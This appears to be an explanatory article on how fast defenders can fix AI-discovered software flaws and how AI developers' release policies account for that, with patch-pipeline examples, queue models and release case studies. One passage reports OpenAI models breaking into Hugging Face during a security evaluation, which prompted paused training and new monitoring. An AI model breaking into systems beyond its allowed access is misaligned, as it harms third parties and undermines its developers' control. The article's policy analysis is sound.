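# Defenders' capacity to absorb AI-enabled cyberattacks, and its place in decisions to release AI models

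## What it takes to turn a discovered flaw into a protected system

Absorption capacity, in cybersecurity, is the rate at which defenders can check reports of software flaws, fix them, test and install the fixes, confirm that they work, and contain attacks on whatever is still unfixed. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow, such as read private files or take over the machine. AI models can now find these flaws, and write code that exploits them, faster than many organisations can fix them. A company about to release such a model therefore has some reason to ask how much repair work defenders can handle, and whether that should affect when it releases the model or who gets access.

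The question became pressing in 2026, when models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at first available only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, found thousands of serious flaws. *SoK* (2026), by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, found that the number of newly disclosed flaws more than doubled that year. According to the technology policy programme Aspen Digital, the constraints are now validating reports, software maintainers' time and everyone else's ability to absorb patches, rather than finding flaws.

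### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In an invented but ordinary case, a medical-device company builds a free, open-source library for decoding image files into its X-ray viewer, and a hospital runs the viewer on forty workstations. One line of the library's code mishandles malformed images, so an attacker can take over a workstation by getting the right file onto it.

First, an outside researcher, one of the library's own programmers, a tool that bombards the code with random input, or an AI agent has to find the bug. Until recently this step was the bottleneck, because few people had the skill. The finder then writes privately to the library's maintainer, the person (often an unpaid volunteer) who looks after the code. By custom the maintainer gets a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the finder publishes the details. Lbath and colleagues point out that this custom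 assumes discoveries are rare. It works only if nobody else finds the same bug in the meantime. They cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year.

Before fixing anything, the maintainer has to check whether the report is true. Automated tools raise many false alarms, so a good report includes an input that triggers the flaw on demand, as proof. If the report doesn't include one, the maintainer has to work out whether such an input exists.

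The same maintainer usually has to write the patch, the code change that removes the flaw. A patch can block the one known malicious image and pass all the project's tests, yet leave the underlying mistake in place. In a set of 4,080 security fixes cited by Lbath and colleagues, about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability fully. If people still use older versions of the library, the maintainer may also have to adapt the patch for each of them, which is called backporting. The patch then needs testing, because a faulty update can itself do harm. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world.

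After the maintainer publishes the corrected library, the hospital is still as exposed as before, because its workstations run the device company's program with the old library inside. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the period when a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its code have not yet put it into their products. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix and, if they meet the deadline, allows 30 more for users to install it before publishing the details. When a fix has to pass through several companies, the first can use up much of that time.

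When the device company's update arrives, the hospital's staff still have to put it in place. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, from the US standards institute, describes the steps. Staff have to know that they run the affected program, which requires a software inventory detailed enough to list libraries. They have to judge how much the flaw matters, schedule the work, confirm that the patch is genuine, test it and install it. The work may have to wait for a planned outage, or for an update to other software that exchanges data with the viewer. Equipment that affects human safety can require long testing and certification, and installing an update ahead of the manufacturer's schedule may void the warranty. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the program, there will be no patch to install.

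Last, somebody checks that the patch is installed and has taken effect on all forty machines, and keeps checking that nobody removes it. A workstation that received the update but never restarted may still be running the old code.

In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that writing a patch often takes less money and time than working out what else the change will affect, backporting it, fitting it into a release schedule and waiting for customers to upgrade. None of those other tasks is a problem of writing code, so if Sistany is right, models that write good patches will reduce defenders' work less than their scores on repair benchmarks suggest. But Sistany knows of no published breakdown of how the money and time are divided, and presents the claim as a hypothesis to test.

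### The public records: CVE, NVD and KEV

Once a flaw is public, it normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that everyone who discusses it means the same flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the scheme. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and others can volunteer to assign the identifiers within an agreed scope. CVE counts therefore include only the flaws these bodies chose to record, and may omit those that a company finds and fixes quietly.

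The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists every CVE and adds the information the hospital's staff need to rank their work, mainly a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST, which runs the database, used to try to add this information to every CVE. It stopped in April 2026 because its analysts couldn't keep up with submissions, even in a year of record output, and it now prioritizes records that meet certain criteria (NIST, 2026).

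CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. A flaw is listed if it meets three conditions: it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and there is a clear action for owners to take, such as installing an update. Failed attempts count as evidence, even against a decoy machine set up by researchers, but a published demonstration that an attack would work does not. Because of the third condition, a flaw that attackers already use can stay off the list while owners have no clear remedy, so the catalogue undercounts attacks. For some years, federal agencies had to repair listed flaws by set deadlines. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June updated that rule, and agencies must now repair high-risk flaws quickly while deferring lower-risk ones.

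### The attacker's shorter path

Defenders have to keep services such as hospitals running while they fix a flaw, and attackers don't. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, models the contest over each flaw as a race. The defender has to detect the flaw, then create, test and ship a patch, and protection then grows only as fast as users install it. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and create an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it, before attacking. Each side tries one step per round, and each try succeeds with some probability.

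Suppose, for illustration, that every step succeeds half the time, except shipping, which always works in the model. The attacker then has a working exploit after four rounds on average. The defender ships a fix after seven on average, and all of the installation still remains. The defender falls behind an equally skilled attacker because the defender has more steps to complete.

A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, so called because the vendor has had zero days to prepare. An n-day is a flaw that has already been disclosed or patched, and attackers can still use it on any machine without the fix. Once a patch is released, anyone can skip the work of discovering the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch and working out what mistake the change corrects. The vendor cannot easily prevent this, since users need the patch.

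Working back from a patch to an exploit was long a slow, specialised task, which protected people. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In their tests at Anthropic, AI models did work of this kind in hours. They add that a real attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and escape detection, so those hours cover only one step of a campaign, though historically the one that most needed rare expertise.

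*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) measures the danger by the window of exposure, which is the time defenders take to repair a flaw minus the time attackers take to build a reliable exploit, or zero if the repair comes first. If a hospital needs 40 days to repair a flaw and an attacker needs 30 to build the exploit, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If the attacker's time falls to 3 days and the hospital still takes 40, it is exposed for 37.

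### Absorption capacity as a set of rates

Because many different people do the work, absorption capacity has a separate value at each stage, measured in reports validated, patches written, or updates installed per month. Over any long period, the slowest stage limits the whole process. Faghani describes this as a queue. If valid findings arrive at rate *a* and defenders can repair at most *μ* in the same period, the backlog stays bounded only while *a* is, on average, below *μ*. While *a* is above *μ*, the backlog grows by *a* − *μ* every period.

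This example of a chain uses invented numbers for the X-ray viewer. Each month, twenty real flaws reach the maintainers of the viewer's libraries, who can patch ten. The device company can build six of those patches into its product, and the hospital could install eight. Six flaws a month get repaired, while the queue grows by ten at the maintainers and by four at the device company, and the hospital has staff to spare. If an AI tool doubles the maintainers' output to twenty, their queue stops growing, but the device company's grows by fourteen a month and the hospital still gets six repairs. The hospital may well be worse off, because the other fourteen patches are public and attackers can work backwards from them to find the flaws.

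A rate also leaves out delay and the order in which flaws are fixed. A hospital that installs every available update once a quarter keeps up with any number of them, but can leave each flaw open for three months. Order depends on triage, the sorting of findings by urgency. Faghani's model gives triage its own capacity and lowers the quality of sorting once findings exceed it. Sorting quality halves when findings reach twice that capacity, at a middling setting for how much overload degrades it. The model then treats every open flaw as twice as dangerous, because urgent ones wait behind trivial ones.

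A flood of findings need not slow every stage, and which stage is slowest has to be measured. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared how quickly vendors in Project Glasswing and other vendors fixed flaws reported through an outside programme, the Zero Day Initiative. Although the Glasswing vendors also had a powerful new source of findings to deal with, they became no slower at fixing the outside reports; the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The comparison covers only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed, so a backlog of undisclosed flaws could still be growing.

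### Repair, and what defenders can do without it

Besides repairing the flaw, defenders can detect an intrusion, isolate the affected machines and restore them afterwards. A hospital may do this well but patch badly, or the reverse. Defenders rely mostly on these measures against a zero-day, since no patch exists. For machines that cannot be patched, NIST lists shielding them with firewalls or network segmentation, switching off the vulnerable feature, or retiring the machine.

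These measures give defenders time, but they should not be counted as repairs. Sistany proposes a strict rule that a flaw behind a firewall still counts as unrepaired, because it is still in the product. An organisation that reports shielded and repaired flaws together can show a falling backlog while every bug remains in place, and a single configuration error could expose one to attackers.

The capacities to repair flaws and to contain intrusions interact. In Faghani's model, an intrusion dies out if defenders isolate or clean machines faster than it spreads between them, and otherwise keeps spreading. Unrepaired flaws make each neighbouring machine easier to enter, so defenders need to contain intrusions faster as the backlog grows. Faghani simulated a network of 260 systems with a few highly connected hubs and with flaws discovered at eight times the normal pace. The score for compromised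 systems, weighted by their importance (lower is better), was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with segmentation that weakened the links between systems by 60%, and 0.623 with both. The paper's abstract ranks segmentation above faster repair in networks of this shape, but its table shows the reverse. Since the inputs are assumptions and describe no real network, it is safer to conclude only that the two measures worked best together.

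### Where the idea comes from

In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics objected that openness helps defenders prepare, a principle from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when that principle holds in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argued that publication helps attackers to the extent that they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to use it, an ability the paper called "absorption and application capacity". The same two factors apply to defenders, but protection also requires that enough people work on a solution, that an effective one exists, and that somebody does the work of spreading it to everyone at risk.

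Shevlane and Dafoe used software as their example of the easy case. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch fully resolves the flaw, and automatic updates carry it to users, so disclosure tends to favour the defence. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming the same of their own field, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

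Their description of software still fits a web browser that updates itself, but it fits the X-ray viewer badly and covers only one flaw at a time. They treated absorption as something an actor can or cannot do with a given piece of knowledge, which leaves open what happens when an actor who can absorb one finding a week receives fifty. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies their question to the release of AI models and models the defenders' side as a rate of deployment. In that model, defenders who receive an AI system early gain no protection from it until they finish deploying what they built with it.

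## How developers decide on releasing models with cyber skills today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy listing dangerous abilities an AI model could have and the steps the company will take once a model has them. A release threshold is the point at which a developer must restrict a model, delay it or add safeguards. In all three policies, the thresholds are based on what the model can do and depend little on how fast everyone else can repair software, though companies have mentioned repair speed when explaining particular releases.

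### The written thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber ability. A model is at the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems whose owners have closed the easy ways in) or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws useful to attackers. A model is at the Critical level if, given tools and no human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also at this level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

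OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders a model at the High level, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before its staff use the model at scale. It also commits to securing the model and to "contribute towards improved cyberdefense policies and tools". At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that suit such a model. This duty starts before release because a Critical model could do damage from inside the laboratory, and OpenAI counts its own infrastructure among the systems at risk.

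These definitions contain no figure for how quickly defenders repair flaws, but they still depend loosely on defenders. OpenAI justifies the High level by saying that such a model "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance", so the company must have some view of that balance. The word "hardened" also makes the rating depend on how well targets are protected, so the same model might no longer qualify if owners protected their systems better.

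OpenAI's clause on hardened targets would not cover a model that could break into thousands of poorly maintained hospital networks but failed against a well-run bank, even though those hospitals are the least able to keep up with repairs. The model might still reach High under the clause on useful flaws, depending on how OpenAI interprets it. OpenAI also designed the framework for very large harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack on one hospital falls far below that scale, and a steady rise in such attacks might not count until it was very large.

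The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no cyber threshold. Its table covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research in fields such as weapons and AI itself. The changes Anthropic has logged since it rewrote the policy in February concern other matters, so the version in force when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April had no cyber threshold either. Anthropic restricted the model at its own discretion. Five days before announcing the restriction, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it also remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

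The policy does require Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and to explain in it whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports must cover the dangers in the table and may cover others, so Anthropic could discuss defenders' capacity but is not required to.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February rewrite replaced that commitment with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Any developer that delays a model so that defenders can catch up on repairs faces the same problem, because the delay helps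 defenders only while attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists cyber ability under misuse, alongside harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the concern is how much a model would help someone who means harm. The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protection. Google DeepMind (2025) describes them as marking threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". The company responds by securing the model and limiting how it is deployed, and it starts on these measures before a model reaches the level. In April 2026 it added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

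Google DeepMind's assessors also decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable, and they could consider defenders' capacity at that step. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether they did. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

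On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. According to a summary by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the company's reason was that the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

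Of the year's main release decisions, this one comes closest to being about defenders' capacity to absorb attacks, because Anthropic's stated reason was that defenders were not ready. But Anthropic did not tie the restriction to any measured level of repair.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the organisations that got the model instead. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a "head start". The launch partners were seven technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners would use the model in their own defensive work, and Anthropic would share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

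Most of these partners write software that many other people run. Starting with them is sensible, since a flaw fixed at the source can be fixed for everyone downstream. As a result, though, the programme added capacity mainly at the early stages of repair. In the X-ray viewer example, Glasswing might help the maintainers of the image library but not the hospital.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, on top of roughly 50 initial partners. The company had spent several weeks working with the partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It also cited the more than 10,000 serious flaws that the partners had found, but that figure would be the same if most of the flaws were still unfixed. The talks with maintainers probably gave Anthropic a better idea of how repairs were going, though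 it did not present them as a measurement.

*Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page on the most recent model in the series, describes the later steps. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, only to a small group of vetted partners. The model then became unavailable for a time. Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls and approved the access. The government therefore helped decide who could use the model, although none of the three companies' policies includes a government decision as a threshold.

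Anthropic has since moved from a list of chosen partners toward an application process. Under its Cyber Verification Program, security teams can apply for advanced cyber functions in Mythos 5.2 and several other models. This is managed access, in which only approved users get the model, through a service the developer controls. Anthropic described the principle in 2024, when it planned to vet partners for general trustworthiness and for how beneficial their intended use was, to make up for the lighter safeguards on what the model could do for them. By default, Mythos customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse.

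Everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Anthropic says it developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level abilities more broadly. It had been cautious in April because the industry needed time, but its reason for general release was that it could now keep the dangerous functions from the public. That is a good reason if the safeguards work, but it does not depend on whether defenders used the time to catch up.

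### OpenAI's access tiers and the Critical rating

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach the High level. On a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players prove a break-in by retrieving hidden text, GPT-5 had scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November.

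On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model called Astra. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High or below. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. Some work on the model continued, though OpenAI had not yet confirmed whether Astra was at the Critical level.

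Eleven days later, OpenAI announced further measures. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed them to the results for Astra and a separate incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. New monitoring was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and increased the computing required by roughly 20%. OpenAI also said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

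These measures slowed OpenAI down, but their purpose was to keep control of its own models. The length of the pause presumably did not depend on how quickly hospitals and other defenders could install patches.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first the company had given. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra and called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The framework allows the release of a model rated Critical but requires OpenAI to have strong enough safeguards, which the company judged it now had.

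OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in tiers. A limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI conceded that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

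The release schedule had little to do with how long repairs take. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. Under the usual 90-day custom, a maintainer who received a report of a flaw on the day of the warning would have had nine weeks left to fix it when the model came out. The gap between Daybreak members getting access and ordinary customers getting it was even shorter, too short for most organisations to find a flaw with the model, write a patch and get it installed. Restricting the strongest functions for longer gives defenders more time, provided that the safeguards on the general version hold.

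OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, which its *Safety* news page lists under 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, followed in mid-November. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the checks a model now passes on its way to public release. OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment during research, tests its alignment and watches its behaviour when staff begin to use it, and protects against misuse once outsiders have it. A review comes before each move to the next stage. All these checks concern the model or the company's control over it.

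OpenAI's policy proposals do address defenders' readiness. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants defenders to be able to "find and fix weaknesses before cyber offensive capabilities become widely available". It calls on governments to require better security and on AI companies to give defenders access to advanced models. But OpenAI's framework gives the company no way to delay a release if the window turns out to be too short.

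### Moonshot removes attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot took a different approach because it intended to let anyone download its model. Anthropic and OpenAI can vet customers, monitor their use and cut them off. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can do none of this and cannot recall the model later, so any restriction has to be in the weights.

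Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after launching the model, according to Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

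Moonshot's stated reason for removing some of the model's cyber capability concerns attackers, but defenders lose the same nine and a half points and get the weights no earlier than attackers do. Defenders do not have to apply for access, which may matter to a small organisation that Anthropic or OpenAI would never have picked as a partner. An attacker with enough skill and computing power could train the published model further and perhaps restore some of the capability Moonshot removed.

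### Governments as consultants and testers

Apart from the export controls on Mythos 5, the governments in these cases mostly advised or tested. The US government took part in the talks before Glasswing's expansion, and OpenAI asked government agencies to test Astra. According to GovAI, companies' own policy frameworks served as a foundation for laws including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* under an EU code of practice to summarize how it assesses and reduces large-scale risks. If a company's framework does not measure defenders' capacity, a law that makes the company publish and follow it does not by itself add that measure.

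The best public test of the Astra models' abilities came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (2026), which published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on 1 December, after both models had been released. The range is a simulated company network for practising attacks. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Only in April had a model, Mythos Preview, first beaten the institute's small and weakly defended network. The institute thinks the new result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

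The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer would first have to get round. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real company with a good security team might have stopped the attack partway, but the test had no active defenders, so it didn't measure how often that would happen.

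The result is more worrying for patching. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. This suggests that a company could install every patch on the day it was published and still be open to such an attack, because the models used flaws that nobody had found before.

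## The case for holding release to the pace of repair

One view is that a developer should widen access to the best flaw-finding models only as fast as defenders can fix what they find. Defenders can't patch a flaw until somebody finds it, which seems to favor giving them all the best model at once. But each valid report creates work, and a team that is already fully occupied can't repair more flaws just because it receives more reports. Extra findings then increase the number of known, open flaws without increasing the number of repairs.

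Maintainers were complaining of overload by the spring of 2026. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. In May, Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

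### Adaptation buffers and overloaded hospitals

The general argument predates these complaints. Developers and regulators mostly manage the dangers of advanced AI by restricting what models can do and who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that relying on such restrictions alone becomes less feasible as models get cheaper to develop. The paper recommends complementing them with "adaptation", meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread. Faster patching would be one such change. If release were held to the pace of repair, the state of adaptation would determine how long restrictions last.

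In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the restricted period the "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use this time, between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability, to prepare. The gap always closes, because the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. Toner says developers can lengthen it by delaying wide availability or by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. An accurate warning six months ahead gives defenders as much time as a six-month delay and does not require withholding the model.

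In *Lawfare*, Ee and Kraprayoon compare the surge in findings to Covid-19. Hospitals could treat most patients, but not as fast as cases arrived. Slowing the spread helped because a hospital that can't admit a thousand people this week may be able to admit them over two months. China kept the virus out for two years but left many vulnerable elderly people unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when it lifted the restrictions. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that restricting a model while nobody improves repair could similarly lead to a wave of attacks once the restrictions are lifted. They also acknowledge that delay has drawbacks. Useful products arrive later, outsiders can't check a developer's claims about a model they can't use, and the gap between organisations with and without access widens.

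The comparison with hospitals fails in one respect, because slowing an epidemic keeps people healthy in the meantime, but slowing the discovery of software flaws doesn't remove any of them.

None of these authors proposes a rule linking access to a measured rate of repair. Toner opposes indefinite restriction, and Ee and Kraprayoon mainly want governments to help defenders use AI. When Anthropic explained in May why it was still withholding models like Mythos Preview from the public, the reason it gave was that no company yet had strong enough safeguards against misuse. It also warned of a risky interim in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, but did not give this as its reason for withholding the models.

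Anthropic follows something close to the rule when it reports flaws itself. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises to "pace our submissions to what maintainers can actually absorb". The company tries to agree on a rate with a project before sending it many findings, and makes an exception for flaws that attackers already use. A developer can do this while it and a few partners do most of the searching. After a general release, thousands of customers search on their own and nobody sets their combined pace, which is the best reason to control access to the model as well as the flow of reports.

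### Faghani's queue, step by step

Faghani puts the phrase "faster than defenders can absorb" into equations. A system contains *U* hidden flaws. New code adds to them, while discovery and the retirement of old code reduce them. In a normal week, people searching the code find a fraction *λ* of the hidden flaws, which depends on how much of the system is exposed and how hard and how well they search. AI multiplies that fraction by *k*. Only a share *θ* of the findings is real and worth acting on, so the number of findings that join the repair queue each week is

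*a* = *θkλU*.

The backlog grows while *a* exceeds *μ*, the most the team can repair in a week. Faghani's critical acceleration factor is the value of *k* at which the two are equal:

*k*<sub>crit</sub> = *μ* / (*θλU*).

The bottom of the fraction is simply the number of findings that arrived each week before AI sped up the search.

A hypothetical team that can close 40 findings a week and receives 30 has a critical factor of 40/30, or 1.33, so it can handle a third more findings. If AI doubles the number it receives to 60, the team falls behind by 20 a week. After 26 weeks the backlog is 520, and at 40 repairs a week a new finding waits 13 weeks.

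Thirteen weeks is 91 days, one day more than maintainers customarily get before a finder publishes the details of a flaw. They will often get less, because Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. A team that took findings in order of arrival would have a 30-day queue in the ninth week of the surge. A sensible team would fix the serious flaws first, and so would keep meeting the 30-day deadline for longer.

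Faghani works with averages, which makes the limit look safer than it is. According to *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026), real flaws arrive in bursts, and some take far longer to handle than most. Work piles up before arrivals reach the limit even in the simplest textbook queue, where arrivals and repair times vary at random but without such extremes. In that queue, a team that can repair 40 findings a week would have an average of 3 on hand if 30 arrived each week, and 19 if 38 did. A developer that widened access until arrivals matched repair capacity would therefore have gone too far.

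The backlog of 520 also overstates the surge, because it assumes a constant supply of hidden flaws although each discovery uses one up. Suppose the team's software starts with 3,000 hidden flaws, programmers add 30 a week, and searchers normally find 1% of the total a week, all of them real. Doubling the search rate to 2% produces 60 findings in the first week, but the number falls as the stock shrinks. The backlog peaks at about 450 after a little over a year, and the team clears it in the third year. In the long run findings return to 30 a week however fast the search is, because people can't keep finding flaws faster than programmers create them. Faghani distinguishes this temporary shock from the permanent flow of new flaws. The temporary shock can justify widening access to a model gradually, but not restricting it permanently.

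### From a backlog to a spreading intrusion

Overload also makes triage worse. When more findings arrive than the team can sort, Faghani sets triage quality at 1 / (1 + *γ*(*L* − 1)), where *L* is the number of arrivals divided by the number the team can sort, and *γ* is the team's sensitivity to overload. If the invented team can sort 40 findings a week and receives 60, and *γ* is 1, triage quality falls to two-thirds and each open flaw counts as one and a half times as dangerous.

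The backlog then affects how easily an intrusion spreads. A machine with *B* open flaws has a susceptibility of 1 − *e*<sup>−*ζB*</sup>, where 0 means an intruder on a neighbouring machine can't get in and 1 means the machine offers no resistance. With *ζ* at Faghani's usual setting of 0.55, one open flaw gives a susceptibility of 0.42 and two give 0.67.

That difference can determine whether an intrusion dies out. Suppose an intruder on one machine would break into two others a week if both were fully susceptible, and defenders take a week on average to clean a machine. With one open flaw on each machine, every compromised machine leads to about 0.85 more before defenders clean it, so the intrusion shrinks. With two open flaws the figure is 1.33, and the intrusion grows. Halving the strength of the links between machines then lowers the figure to 0.67. Faghani's theorem gives this threshold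 for networks of any shape, provided the backlog changes slowly compared with the intrusion.

An extra flaw does less to help an intrusion spread when a machine already has many. The fifth open flaw raises susceptibility by only about 0.05. Finding many more flaws in a badly maintained network therefore has little effect on how an intrusion spreads, though each one still gives attackers another way to start one.

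Faghani ran the 260-system simulation with discovery at one to ten times its normal speed, and faster discovery led to more damage. That is the simulation's most direct support for pacing, since the speed of discovery is what a developer partly controls when it decides who gets a model. The fuller results for the network with hubs, at eight times normal discovery, also include backlog and speed of compromise:

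| Defence | Average backlog | Damage, weighted by importance | Time steps until 20% compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair capacity doubled | 0.330 | 0.657 | 2.41 |
| Links between systems weakened by 60% (segmentation) | 0.883 | 0.828 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 2.38 |

Adding segmentation to faster repair helped only a little. These figures contradict the abstract's conclusion in favor of segmentation, though it might still hold at other settings. The sizes of the two measures are arbitrary, and there is no reason to assume that doubling repair capacity takes the same money or effort as weakening links by 60%.

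Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) gives a separate argument for stronger boundaries. In its model, an attacker who must pass three layers of defence, each with a 10% chance of failing, succeeds on a given path 0.1% of the time. With 100 independent paths, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%. Repairing enough flaws to close half the paths would cut that to 4.9%, whereas adding a fourth layer to every path would cut it to 1%. If real networks behaved this way, a developer that delayed release until repair caught up might be waiting for the less useful defence. But the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that real paths share passwords and equipment, so one failure can open many at once. It uses the model to illustrate relationships rather than to predict outcomes.

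The simulation is also a poor test of the runaway repair queue. If the table counts backlog per system, as Faghani's graph does, each system had fewer than one open flaw on average. Under every defence, attackers took over a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within the first three of 70 steps. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from how easily the simulated intrusions spread, and very little from a backlog of hundreds of unrepaired flaws.

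The model's hardest parameter to calibrate to a real organisation would be *ζ*, which most organisations can't observe. Faghani varied it from 0.05 to 2 and found that the damage depended heavily on it at the lower values. A company could more easily estimate *μ*, from the rate at which it closes repair tickets, and *k*, by comparing the findings of AI-assisted tests with those of its usual ones. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model would need these figures from thousands of organisations, along with how long each takes to patch.

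### Why more searching may favour attackers first

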